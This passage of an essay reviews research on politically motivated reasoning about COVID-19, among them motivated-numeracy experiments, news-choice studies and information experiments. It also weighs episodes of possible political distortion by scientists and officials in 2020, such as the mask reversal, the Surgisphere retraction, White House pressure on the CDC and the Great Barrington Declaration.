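Thaler's test is precise, but nobody learns about a pandemic from messages that compare the truth with their own median guess. Other researchers have looked for tests that use more natural information. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) told one group a politically relevant fact and asked for their opinion. They gave another group the same fact as a hypothetical and asked what their opinion would be if it were true. According to a summary by Little and Nunnari (2025) in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, people responded less to the real fact than to the hypothetical one, especially if it was unfavorable to their views. Motivated resistance could explain this, but so could distrust of researchers, which gives participants a reason to doubt a fact presented as real but not a hypothetical.

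Little and Salvatore Nunnari, an economist at Bocconi University, propose a test that works despite differences in trust. A Bayesian who receives the same information in a different order should end up with the same belief, because multiplying by two likelihood ratios gives the same answer in either order. A motive can make the order matter. A woman who knows that her party supports a proposal before she reads an argument against it may dismiss or ignore the argument, but if she reads the argument first, she has no partisan reason to dismiss it.

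In the first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans saw six real state ballot measures, such as a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present either party's politicians as its backers. Participants saw these endorsements either before or after a reason to vote for or against the measure.

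Participants showed all the familiar signs of bias. They rated reasons that agreed with their initial opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party influenced their vote more than twice as much as a favorable reason did. But an endorsement had no more influence when people saw it first, and people were no better at remembering reasons that suited their party. The signs of bias may therefore have come from people who sincerely believed that their party tended to be right.

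Little and Nunnari acknowledge that the test would miss a motive that had shaped people's priors before the experiment but didn't affect how they responded to new information. They also chose measures with support in both parties, so accepting the wrong argument was probably easier for participants than changing sides on reopening would have been for a committed partisan.

The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a measure. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those who had to argue in favor were about 7% more likely to back the measure than those who had to argue against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. The extra effect is hard to explain without motivated reasoning, because everyone had read the information by the time they argued. People who knew their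 side in advance were also more likely to use the points that supported it, and their opinions moved toward it as they read.

Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that arguing about politics may prompt more motivated reasoning than belonging to a party does, and that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. If the same was true in 2020, the people most at risk of motivated reasoning were those on either side who read each new study to use it against someone. Ben and Danielle, the Midwesterners who did not know what to believe, had much less reason to read that way.

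## What did experiments on pandemic evidence find?

The most direct test of whether party loyalty distorted how Americans read pandemic data found no detectable effect. In the last week of October 2020, Maguire, Persson and colleagues showed people results from invented studies of masks, lockdowns, vaccines and a drug. Republicans and Democrats interpreted the results equally well, they reported in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022). The researchers had predicted a difference. Their method came from an American experiment on gun control in which politics strongly affected how people interpreted data, especially people who were good with numbers. Politics also had more effect in pandemic experiments that let people choose their news.

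### Skin cream and gun control

The gun-control experiment was the original test of motivated numeracy. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for why Americans disagree about questions that science can answer. People who are good with numbers should disagree less than everyone else if the cause is that too many people understand science poorly, but more if people use whatever ability they have to defend their group's position.

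In spring 2013 the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and a table of results from a made-up study. Some participants saw a study of a new cream for skin rashes, and others saw a study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The table always had the same four numbers, but the researchers swapped the column headings so that the cream or the ban worked in one version and backfired in the other.

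Maguire and colleagues reused those numbers for COVID-19. The table below shows one version, labeled as a study of masks. Participants saw only the four counts, not the last column, which gives the answer.

| | Tested positive | Tested negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wore a mask | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not wear a mask | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The right comparison is between shares, and a smaller share of people caught the virus with masks (223 of 298) than without them (107 of 128). A hurried reader may instead compare the 223 mask wearers who caught it with the 75 who did not, or with the 107 people who caught it without a mask. Both comparisons make masks look harmful, but 223 is larger than 107 mostly because more people in the study wore masks. If the column headings are swapped, the same two shortcuts wrongly make masks look helpful.

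In the 2013 experiment, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. More numerate participants did better on the skin cream problem, but even in the top half of numeracy scores, slightly fewer than half got it right. In the top tenth, 75% did.

Politics affected how people read the gun-ban table but not the skin-cream table. Among people who had answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, Kahan and colleagues estimated that those whose politics agreed with the right answer on the gun ban were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among people who had answered only three correctly, the gap was 25 points. This 20-point difference is the evidence for motivated numeracy, but its margin of error was 16 points either way, so the true difference may have been quite small.

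The researchers propose that people stop thinking when they reach an answer they like. A Democrat who is good with numbers glances at the table, gets the impression that the gun ban raised crime, dislikes that answer and checks the arithmetic. An equally able Republican gets the same impression and accepts it without checking. Someone who is bad with numbers may also want to check but is less likely to find the mistake.

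### Attempts to repeat the result

Most attempts to repeat the finding have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One mixed result came from Emil Persson, who also worked on the COVID-19 experiment, and four colleagues. According to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024), they tested 3,000 people and did not find that numeracy generally widened the political gap.

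Kahan and Peters suggested that other researchers had failed because they used small samples of easily recruited people who were not typical of the country. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers agreed that it was suitable. In January 2022 each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when its result suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy equally whether the result suited them or not. On gun control, the political gap was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among those with above-average numeracy. This is the reverse of motivated numeracy, although the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

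Participants had stated their views beforehand, so the researchers could also try to separate the effects of political identity and prior belief. People were 6 points more accurate when the result agreed with their prior belief, and still 8 points more accurate when it suited their politics. The 8-point difference is evidence of a political motive but doesn't prove one, because a brief question measures beliefs only roughly and political identity may reflect beliefs that the question missed.

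Difficulty with the arithmetic does not fully explain the political gap. In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) gave 1,202 people six tables each and made some of the tables much easier. In the easiest skin-cream table, 20 of 30 patients improved with the cream and 15 of 30 improved without it. Even on the easy political tables, people answered correctly more often when the right answer suited their politics, and this gap was neither wider nor narrower among more numerate people.

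Some participants may have seen the right answer and refused to give it. Others may have been answering a different question, about what gun laws do in general rather than what this one study shows. Baker and colleagues told participants to interpret only the data in front of them, but acknowledge that some people may find it hard to set their other beliefs aside.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, proposed that the original result may arise because people who reason well rely more heavily on their prior beliefs about a topic, whatever their party's position. Yu and Opfer found some support for this among 1,000 people recruited on Mechanical Turk in 2021. Numeracy did not reliably widen the gap between liberals and conservatives, but it did widen the gap between people whose opinion agreed with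 the data and people whose opinion did not. This happened for skin cream as well as guns, and party loyalty cannot explain the skin cream result because neither party has a position on skin cream.

That finding needs to be replicated, because Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis in advance. On the skin-cream tables, their participants were right 37% of the time when the data agreed with their opinion and 61% of the time when it did not, the opposite of what confirmation bias would produce.

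### The COVID-19 tables

Maguire and colleagues recruited 2,227 Americans online in the week before the presidential election and kept 1,500 after removing those who rushed or failed attention checks. Each participant read one table about skin cream and another about one of five COVID-19 topics. Four of these topics were politically charged, and the researchers predicted which result supporters of each party would find easier to accept.

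| Invented study | Result expected to suit Republicans | Result expected to suit Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care in two districts, one under lockdown | More deaths with lockdown | Fewer deaths with lockdown |
| Infections with and without masks | More infections with masks | Fewer infections with masks |
| Side effects of a vaccine and a placebo | Fewer side effects with the vaccine | More side effects with the vaccine |
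| Deaths among hospital patients given hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted | Fewer deaths with the drug | More deaths with the drug |

None of the predictions held. The parties differed little on any of the four topics. When the researchers combined the topics, the odds of a correct answer were 0.99 times as high for people whose party the result suited as for people whose party it did not suit (1 would mean no effect). People who were good with numbers were no more partisan than anyone else.

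The prediction about the vaccine was questionable. The researchers based it partly on doubts that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, had expressed about a vaccine released under Trump. But in Priniski and Holyoak's spring surveys, people who feared a future vaccine were also more likely to think the virus was mild, a view more common among conservatives. If Republicans were the more suspicious party, the researchers scored a quarter of the topics in the wrong direction in their combined analysis, which could have hidden part of a real effect.

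The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The combined analysis covered 880 Republicans and Democrats, and in a sample that size, chance alone can shift the difference in accuracy by six or seven percentage points in either direction. Maguire and colleagues report an interval of 0.93 to 1.05 around the odds ratio, but that is too narrow for 880 right-or-wrong answers. A simple calculation gives roughly 0.76 to 1.29. Results for single topics are much less certain, since only about 55 people from each party saw each version of the lockdown table. The combined result is compatible with a gap of 4 or 5 points, but it is hard to reconcile with the 9 points that Stagnaro and colleagues found on other subjects, and harder still with gaps of 25 or 45 points like those in the gun-control experiment.

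*The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2023) describes a similar experiment that used data about mask mandates and offered participants money for accuracy. The researchers announced the payment before showing participants the data, to test whether it changed what people learned from the table and not only what they were willing to report. Stagnaro and colleagues count it among the failures to replicate motivated numeracy.

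The subject of the table mattered much more than party did in the Swedish team's experiment. The fifth COVID-19 table, which the researchers meant to be neutral, compared how often COVID-19 and flu patients had a dry cough. Across both versions of the table, 86% of participants concluded that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19. As a result, 84% were right when the data supported that conclusion, and 91% were wrong when the data showed the opposite. Comparing counts instead of shares would have led to the wrong answer in both versions, so it cannot explain this pattern. Most people seem to have answered from what they had already heard about COVID-19. Answers about hydroxychloroquine and the vaccine also leaned toward one conclusion regardless of the data, though less strongly.

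### Does a lack of reasoning explain the divide?

Maguire and colleagues conclude that political disagreement about COVID-19 is more likely to come from a lack of reasoning than from politically motivated reasoning. The dry-cough table is good evidence that people often answer without reasoning, but it is weak evidence about why Democrats and Republicans disagree, because both make the same mistake.

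A lack of reasoning could divide Republicans and Democrats if they started with different beliefs and those beliefs shaped how they read the table. In that case, their answers about masks and lockdowns should have differed, but they did not. The researchers also could not check whether Republicans and Democrats in their sample started with different beliefs about masks, because they inferred the influence of prior beliefs from the pattern of mistakes.

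Their numeracy results do not fit the explanation well either. If people went wrong because they did not work through the numbers, more numerate people should have made fewer mistakes, as they did in the experiments by Baker and Stagnaro and their colleagues, but they did no better on the political COVID-19 tables. Because numeracy made no difference on these tables, they are also a poor test of whether people use their skill selectively.

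Yu and Opfer provide better evidence that people struggle with the task itself. They showed half of their participants the same numbers on two lines of equal length, shaded to mark the share of each group with each outcome, so nobody had to calculate it. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. The lines helped as much with skin cream as with gun control, so they reduced mistakes in general rather than political ones in particular. Yu and Opfer also cite earlier experiments in which people who saw fatality data on such lines were less likely to conclude that COVID-19 was less deadly than flu.

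A more basic limitation is that people can read a table correctly and still not believe it. A bar owner who opposes restrictions could see that masks reduced infections in an invented study, then decide that the study was badly run or that its researchers were biased. Much of the argument in 2020 was about whether to believe the evidence and how to interpret it. Nobody disputed that 50 of the 3,330 people in the Santa Clara survey had tested positive, and the Midwesterners whom Ternullo interviewed often accepted the same official figures but disagreed about what they meant. An invented study by unnamed researchers also gives readers little to be suspicious of.

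Anthony Washburn and Linda Skitka tested both steps before the pandemic in *Science denial across the political divide* (2018). They asked people to interpret a study's results, told them the correct interpretation, and then asked whether they agreed with it and trusted the researchers. Both liberals and conservatives tended to misread results that conflicted with their attitudes, and to reject the correct interpretation once they heard it. An experiment that only asks people to interpret results would miss this rejection. It could have gone undetected with the COVID-19 tables, although participants there did not misread the results along partisan lines.

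### Choosing what to read

Outside experiments, people choose their own news, so they rarely see the same data as their political opponents. In *Biases in Information Selection and Processing*, Faia, Fuster and colleagues (2021) studied how Americans chose their news in May 2020, while states were reopening.

In the first of two surveys, 2,440 people forecast deaths and unemployment for the end of the year. They then chose to read about health or the economy, and picked an optimistic or a pessimistic headline. One health headline reported evidence that the virus was less deadly than people had believed, and the other reported that two forecasting models projected a steep rise in deaths. Half the participants received the article they had picked, and the rest received the one they had turned down.

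People who were already pessimistic tended to choose the pessimistic article. Of those who thought the lockdown restrictions should have been stricter, 79% preferred an article on health to one on the economy, compared with 36% of those who thought the restrictions had gone too far. The researchers found no sign of wishful thinking, since people with more to lose from the pandemic did not avoid bad news about it.

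People who got the article they wanted rated it as more informative and more reliable. They were also willing to spend $4.50 more on advertising for its publisher, from a $50 budget that the researchers provided. They learned more from the article too, as measured by their forecasts of deaths and unemployment. The difference in tone between the two health articles changed these forecasts by 4 to 5 percentage points more among readers who had received their choice, and the difference between the two economic articles changed them by 8 to 11 points more. The articles also had a larger effect on how these readers divided a $20 donation between the World Health Organization, which had warned against lifting lockdowns too fast, and FreedomWorks, a conservative and libertarian group that wanted to reopen sooner.

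Faia and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias and think the reliability ratings are hard to explain without it. This claim is too strong, because the researchers randomly assigned the articles but not people's preferences for them. People who chose the gloomy article they read were therefore more pessimistic to begin with than those who read it against their wishes. Like the teacher in the earlier example, someone who already expects many deaths has a legitimate reason to find a forecast of many deaths more believable. The smaller change in forecasts may come from confirmation bias, in which people count the same prior belief twice, or, without any such bias, from a lower opinion of the forecasters.

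The second survey added the names of news outlets. A new group of 1,571 people chose between an optimistic article about progress toward a vaccine and a pessimistic one about a report that the pandemic would probably last two years. The optimistic article came from *The New York Times* and the pessimistic one from Fox News, a combination the researchers picked because most people expected the reverse. Some participants saw the sources before choosing, some learned them afterward, and some never learned them.

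After the researchers accounted for participants' other characteristics, liberals were 8 to 9 points more likely than others to choose the pessimistic article when the sources were hidden. Liberals were 16 to 18 points less likely to choose it when the sources were visible, and participants' earlier pessimism about the pandemic no longer predicted their choice. Many people evidently cared more about who had published an article than about whether its headline matched their expectations.

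The source had much less influence on what people concluded from the article. Liberals who learned that their pessimistic article came from Fox News wanted to spend about $17 less on advertising its publisher. But they changed their forecasts about as much as liberals who did not know its source, and their support for future lockdowns rose more. Like Paul in the earlier example, they may have found the warning more convincing because it came from a source they expected to downplay the virus.

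That is some evidence against the idea that people reject whatever comes from the other side. It is limited because these liberals had picked the article by its headline before they learned the source, so they had no reason to resist its message, though they may have disliked the publisher.

### Giving both parties the same facts

If Republicans and Democrats disagreed mainly because they had seen different news, the same news should affect them similarly. Rothwell, Makridis and colleagues (2023), in *Information, partisanship, and preferences in a pandemic*, tested this in the first week of December 2020. They gave 5,009 American adults one of nine short, factual statements each, then asked about policies, personal plans and beliefs. One statement, the baseline for comparison with the others, reported a record 171,376 new cases on November 13. Others were more reassuring, such as the fact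 that children aged 14 and under accounted for 0.09% of COVID-19 deaths.

The most persuasive statement came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a doctors' association that wanted students physically present in school. People who read it were 15 percentage points more likely to support in-person teaching in elementary and secondary schools, an effect nearly as large as the 18-point gap in support between Republicans (72%) and Democrats (54%). Readers were also 11 points more likely to expect to eat out within a month, although the statement had nothing to do with restaurants. They may have inferred that the overall danger was lower than they had thought.

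Democrats and Republicans mostly responded alike to the evidence. For each statement and question, the researchers tested whether the parties responded differently. The difference was statistically significant in none of the tests on personal plans, 16% of those on policy and 25% of those on beliefs, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The differences in beliefs tended to narrow the gap between the parties. Reassuring facts made Democrats more confident that they could avoid infection and that the virus was under control in their state, but had less effect on Republicans.

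Rothwell and colleagues' evidence that information changed opinions is stronger than their evidence that it changed both parties' opinions equally. Only about 560 people saw each statement, so a typical test would miss a difference of less than about 14 points between the parties. No group answered without reading a statement first, so some of the 15-point effect on schooling may be due to alarm among people who read about record cases. The researchers asked their questions immediately after people read the statements, so they could not tell whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

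Even so, this experiment tests whether people accept evidence more directly than the table-reading tasks do, because participants had to apply a fact to their own opinions. Many did, whichever party they belonged to. Little and Nunnari's 2025 ballot-measure study also found that people could respond to politically relevant information without any clear sign that party loyalty had distorted their response. Together with the choice of articles in Faia's surveys, these results suggest that in 2020 the parties diverged more because they saw different evidence than because they processed the same evidence differently. But politics strongly influenced which source people chose. Some may have trusted that source more, and others may have wanted to avoid an unwelcome argument, but neither experiment can distinguish between these reasons.

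### Is one party more biased than the other?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives are more biased than liberals when they reason about politics. Washburn and Skitka found similar bias on both sides. Peter Ditto and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), which combined 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 participants. The experiments measured how much more favorably people judged the same information when it supported their politics. The average correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a negligible difference.

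In their reply, *False Equivalence* (2019), Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected, among other things, that people who judge evidence partly by what they already believe are not necessarily biased, so experiments of this kind may not measure bias. Suppose, as an invented example, that Democrats rate a study that favors masks 20 points higher than an identical study that opposes them, and Republicans rate it 20 points lower. The gaps are equal, but if earlier research justifies rating the favorable study 15 points higher, Democrats are off by 5 points and Republicans by 35. On a question where earlier research favored the conservative view, the same calculation would show more bias among liberals. Equal gaps therefore show equal bias only if the earlier evidence favored neither side.

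The table experiments do not settle whether liberals or conservatives were more biased. Maguire and colleagues found no partisan bias to compare between the two sides. Baker and colleagues found a larger political gap among liberals, but liberals made up 51% of their sample and conservatives only 29%, and the liberals may have held stronger views. The topics may also have threatened liberals more. In Rothwell's experiment, Democrats changed their beliefs more in response to reassuring facts. This could mean that they were more open to evidence, or just that they started out more worried and had more room to change.

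Even if both parties were equally prone to bias, one could have been more wrong about the virus than the other. People who trust party leaders will make different mistakes depending on what those leaders claim, which may be why, in March 2020, conservatives played down the virus in the United States but not in Britain.

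## Did scientists and health officials let politics shape what they said?

Some did. The best-documented political interference with pandemic science in 2020 came from the Trump administration, whose appointees tried to change, delay or stop reports by scientists at the CDC. Outside the administration, the clearest case is an open letter in which more than 1,200 health professionals and others supported mass protests in June, after months of official warnings against crowds. Other episodes that critics cite, such as the reversal of advice on masks, look more like mistakes made with poor information, which officials made worse by sounding too certain.

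In a 2025 *Boston Review* forum on the pandemic, the philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall point out that a decision can be reasonable at the time and still turn out badly. Political distortion, by contrast, occurs when people would have described the same evidence differently if it had helped the other side. Outsiders can seldom observe that directly, but they can compare officials' public and private statements and check whether similar cases got similar treatment.

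### The reversal on masks

In February 2020, federal officials told healthy Americans not to wear masks. In a single tweet, Surgeon General Jerome Adams wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public and urged people to stop buying them because health workers needed them. On April 3, the CDC advised people to wear cloth face coverings in public places where they could not keep their distance.

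In the House Oversight Committee's *Fauci Part 2 Transcript* (2024), Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, gave three reasons for having advised against masks. Masks were scarce, and a rush to buy them would have left hospitals short. There was no good evidence that they worked outside hospitals. Scientists also had not yet realized how many infections came from people without symptoms, which he put at 50% to 60%. Fauci said all three assumptions turned out to be wrong, so he changed his mind.

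A shortage is a good reason to ask people not to buy masks, but it doesn't affect whether masks work. Critics therefore suspect that officials told a "noble lie" to protect the hospital supply. The best evidence against this in Fauci's case is an email he sent in February to Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary who had asked him about travel. He told her that drugstore masks were not very effective because the virus could pass through the material. Misleading one traveler would not have helped hospitals, so he probably believed what he wrote.

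His later explanation was less convincing. When a committee lawyer pointed out that neither the fabric nor the virus had changed since then, Fauci said he had meant that such masks fit badly. After changing his mind, he also overstated how well cloth masks work, telling a magazine in July 2020 that homemade masks were as good as ones from surgical supply stores. When the committee asked about this, he could not say what he had based it on. He said that cloth and surgical masks give some protection and that tight-fitting N95 respirators give much more.

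None of this clearly favored a party. The early advice against masks came from Trump's own surgeon general and CDC, before masks became a sign of political loyalty. But health officials did tend to give firm advice on little evidence. Fauci knew of no analysis that had weighed the benefits of masks for young children against the effects on their learning, although the CDC recommended masks from the age of two. Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2020, says in the House Oversight Committee's *Collins Transcript* (2024) that he has never seen evidence for the rule that people should stay six feet apart.

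### Georgia and "human sacrifice"

Five days after Georgia let gyms and salons open, *The Atlantic* ran an article headlined "Georgia's Experiment in Human Sacrifice." Confirmed cases in the state stayed roughly level until June, then rose steeply and peaked in late July. Deaths peaked in August.

The Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee cite the headline in Boston Review's *How Did We Fare on COVID-19?* as an example of the "doomsaying" that greeted reopening. They are right that no immediate surge followed, but the summer wave is hard to interpret. It struck most of the South, including states that had reopened later, so it was not simply the result of Governor Kemp's decision. The six-week delay does not prove the decision harmless either, because many Georgians stayed cautious at first and an epidemic takes time to grow from a low level.

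Macedo and Lee also mention a May 4 *New York Times* headline about models that projected a sharp rise in deaths as states reopened. One projected about 3,000 deaths a day by June 1, roughly three times the actual number. That was a serious failure, but the projection came from a draft circulating inside the Trump administration, so hostility to Trump is unlikely to explain it.

Georgia's case is better evidence about journalism than about science, because a journalist wrote the *Atlantic* article. Trump himself had also said that Kemp was moving too soon. In May, the state's health department published a misleading chart with the dates out of order, which made cases in the worst-hit counties seem to fall steadily. The governor's office apologized and said it was a mistake.

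### The letter on the protests

On May 25 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. Infectious-disease specialists at the University of Washington then drafted an open letter on how health officials should respond. "We do not condemn these gatherings as risky for COVID-19 transmission," the signers wrote. They supported the protests as vital to public health because they considered racism itself a lethal health problem. They also recommended masks and distancing, and asked the police not to use tear gas, which makes people cough.

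They added that they did not support all gatherings, and particularly not protests against stay-at-home orders, which they described as rooted in white nationalism.

Defenders of this position said they were weighing one health risk against another. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote at the time that the danger of not protesting against systemic racism greatly exceeded the harm from the virus. That is a legitimate judgment about priorities, much like Marc Lipsitch's view that the same risk of an outbreak might justify closing one school and opening another. But expertise in infectious disease does not make someone an authority on whether a protest will reduce racism or how many lives that would save.

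The letter is also the closest episode here to a direct test of political distortion, because its signers judged two kinds of outdoor protest at the same time and reached opposite conclusions. They could have distinguished between protests on medical grounds, since masked crowds were safer than unmasked ones, but they did so by cause instead. Someone who wanted to visit a dying parent or hold a funeral could fairly ask why the value of those gatherings had not counted.

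Economists who later compared large American cities found no sign that the protests had sped up the spread of the virus. One reason may be that other residents stayed home more during the protests. The finding does not show that the signers were right, since they had not argued that the risk was low. If anything, it suggests that the outdoor rallies against lockdowns in April had also been less dangerous than many officials feared.

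### The Surgisphere paper

On May 22, four days after Trump said he was taking the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,000 hospital patients with COVID-19. It used records that Surgisphere, a small company, said it had collected from 671 hospitals. About 18% of patients who received hydroxychloroquine alone had died, compared with 9% of those who received neither it nor a related drug. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused its trial of hydroxychloroquine within days.

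Other researchers quickly noticed that the numbers were implausible. For example, Surgisphere's records included more deaths in Australia than the country had reported by that date. More than 100 scientists signed a letter asking to see the data. Surgisphere's founder, Sapan Desai, a co-author of the paper, blamed the Australian figure on a misclassified hospital and defended the rest. But the company would not give outside auditors the full dataset, and on June 4 his three co-authors retracted the paper. The lead author, Mandeep Mehra of Harvard, apologized for not having done enough to check the source.

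Critics see the paper as evidence that a leading journal would print anything that embarrassed Trump. Editors and reviewers may well have been less careful with a result they expected, but there is little reason to think politics produced the data. *The New England Journal of Medicine* had to retract another Surgisphere paper, on heart disease and blood-pressure drugs, which had no such political interest. Surgisphere's figures had also appeared in a preprint favorable to a different drug, ivermectin. The scientists who exposed the *Lancet* paper did so within a week, even though its conclusion was unwelcome to Trump.

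The conclusion was half right, because hydroxychloroquine did not help patients but did not double their death rate either. In RECOVERY, a large randomized British trial, 27% of patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those given usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who distrusted the *Lancet* paper in May were right about the paper, but would have been wrong to conclude that the drug worked.

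### Interference with the CDC

The Trump administration began pressuring the CDC early in the pandemic. On February 25, a senior CDC official said publicly that the virus would inevitably spread in the United States, which contradicted Trump's more hopeful statements. For most of the next six months, the administration kept the agency from holding its own briefings. In May, according to documents that House investigators later released, the White House edited the CDC's guidelines for religious services to remove advice that churches consider meeting online or in cars.

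The *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, the CDC's main scientific publication, where Moreland and colleagues published their study of stay-at-home orders, faced the most persistent pressure. In April the White House put Michael Caputo, a political strategist, in charge of communications at the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department. Caputo and his adviser Paul Alexander, a health researcher, repeatedly tried to change or delay reports that undercut the president. They held up one report on hydroxychloroquine for almost a month while Alexander, who doubted the finding because of who had produced it, questioned its authors' political leanings.

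In an August 8 email, Alexander accused the CDC of writing "hit pieces on the administration" and asked its director to change reports it had already published. Charlotte Kent, the publication's editor, later told House investigators that she had been ordered to delete the email. Two weeks after the email, the CDC's website stopped recommending tests for people who had been exposed to the virus but had no symptoms. The White House task force had written the new guideline, and department officials had posted it over the objections of CDC scientists. The agency restored its earlier advice on September 18, the day after the press reported this.

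Caputo defended his actions by saying that the reports mixed political content with science and that the CDC seldom accepted his office's changes. CDC staff did resist many of them, so not every report from that summer was necessarily compromised. Alexander said he had wanted the reports to be "more upbeat" so that people would feel confident about going out and spending money, and that agencies should not contradict a president's policy. These reasons for changing a report had nothing to do with its accuracy, which sets his case apart from that of an official who misjudged the evidence on masks and later learned better.

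Some Midwestern Democrats told Ternullo that Trump had filled the top of the CDC with "yes men." They were exaggerating, but their claim had some basis in fact.

### Reopening schools

When Trump and his officials demanded in July that schools reopen, they cited the American Academy of Pediatrics' late-June advice in favor of in-person teaching. On July 10 the academy issued a joint statement with the two main teachers' unions and an association of school superintendents. The groups wanted children back in classrooms, but they put more weight on safety, local conditions and money than the academy had in June, and they warned against basing decisions on politics.

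Critics regard the second statement as a retreat from a position that Trump had made embarrassing. The timing supports this view, and so does the choice of partners, because the unions had their own interest in how schools reopened. But the academy did not withdraw its original guidance, and daily cases had risen by more than half since its first statement, which is a good medical reason for more caution. Both explanations could be true, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

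Fauci told the House committee that he had called for reopening schools "as quickly and as safely as possible" about 500 times on television. But people disagreed about what "safely" meant, so a district that wanted to open and one that wanted to stay closed could both have quoted him. For example, he considered better ventilation "absolutely critical," but said it would have been foolish to make schools wait for it, because many older buildings could not have complied.

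Politics did influence what districts decided, apparently more than infection rates did. In their reply to critics, Macedo and Lee cite research by political scientists Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger, who found that districts were more likely to teach in person where Trump had more support and teachers' unions were weaker. The local severity of the pandemic had a "substantively trivial" effect by comparison. In the 2020–21 school year, the 12 most Republican states had 60% more in-person schooling than the 12 most Democratic ones.

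These findings concern elected boards and the communities they served, and do not show that scientists misreported the risk. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that Republican and Democratic areas may have differed in how much risk they would tolerate. Adam Gaffney, a critical care physician near Boston, writes in Boston Review that working-class people and people of color were more likely to favor closing schools because they feared a child would bring the virus home to a vulnerable relative. Many of them live in Democratic districts, so part of what looks like partisanship may have been a reasonable response to greater danger. A board could also have used party affiliation to guess what parents wanted.

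Macedo and Lee complain that Americans heard too little of the evidence from Europe. By May 17, children in 22 European countries had been back at school for three or four weeks, and education ministers had heard of no significant rise in infections as a result. Many American news reports neglected this useful evidence. But infections were falling in most of those countries when schools reopened. By July they were rising quickly in much of the United States, so the comparison was weaker by the time the argument over American schools reached its height.

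The administration, meanwhile, was shaping the evidence in favor of reopening. In July, department officials, not CDC scientists, posted a document to the CDC's website about the importance of reopening schools. The agency quietly removed it in October. Caputo's office delayed a report on how susceptible schoolchildren were to the virus, and Alexander tried to stop Fauci from recommending masks for them.

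### The Great Barrington Declaration

In early October Jay Bhattacharya, the senior author of the Santa Clara study, published a one-page statement against lockdowns with Martin Kulldorff of Harvard and Sunetra Gupta of Oxford. They called it the Great Barrington Declaration, after the Massachusetts town where they had met at a free-market think tank. They proposed "focused protection," which meant shielding the old and infirm while everyone else returned to normal life. As younger people caught the virus and recovered, the population would approach herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that outbreaks die down.

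They argued that lockdowns were doing lasting harm, especially to the poor, and that the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the young. The second claim was sound, since Levin and colleagues' estimates of the risk of death are 1,500 times as high at age 85 as at age 25.

About 80 researchers replied in *The Lancet* that month with the John Snow Memorandum. They called herd immunity through infection "a dangerous fallacy" and argued that it was impossible to isolate the vulnerable, who made up as much as 30% of the population in some places. They acknowledged that lockdowns had damaged people's health and livelihoods but considered restrictions necessary until vaccines arrived.

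Officials reacted more harshly in private. Three or four days after the declaration appeared, Collins emailed Fauci and two colleagues that a proposal by "three fringe epidemiologists" was attracting attention, and called for "a quick and devastating published takedown of its premises." He told the House committee that he had been alarmed because the three had taken their plan to the health secretary almost at once, apparently with help from Scott Atlas, a White House adviser. He feared the plan would become national policy before scientists could debate it, and he believed it would kill tens of thousands of people.

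That is a substantial defense. Collins asked for a published rebuttal, which is an ordinary way for scientists to disagree, and the professors he criticized had access to the cabinet and could make themselves heard. He also said much the same in public, telling *The Washington Post* that the plan was dangerous and outside mainstream science. But when he called them "fringe", he was judging their standing rather than their argument, and it was an odd word for professors at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. He also headed the agency that many medical researchers depended on for money, so scientists who half agreed with the declaration had reason to keep quiet once they knew what he thought.

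Collins also overstated the share of COVID-19 deaths that were among people under 65 when he defended himself to the committee. He put it at 30% or 40%, but in 2020 it was about a fifth.

Later events weakened the case for the declaration's central proposal. Immunity faded, new variants appeared, and the virus kept circulating even though, by one model's estimate, 98% of Americans had been infected at least once by late 2022. Gaffney argues that keeping the virus from the vulnerable was never realistic, and that delaying infections saved lives because vaccines arrived only two months after the declaration. According to an antibody study he cites, four in five Americans had still not caught the virus by May 2021. Wendy Parmet (2026), in *Reflections and Revisionism*, adds that an estimated 176 million Americans had a condition that put them at higher risk, and that the declaration did not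 explain how to protect them.

The John Snow Memorandum also contained mistakes. It said there was no evidence of lasting protection after infection, but people who had recovered turned out to be fairly well protected against severe illness, even when they could catch the virus again. Its title also claimed a "scientific consensus," although the Great Barrington Declaration was evidence that experts disagreed.

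### Macedo and Lee's case

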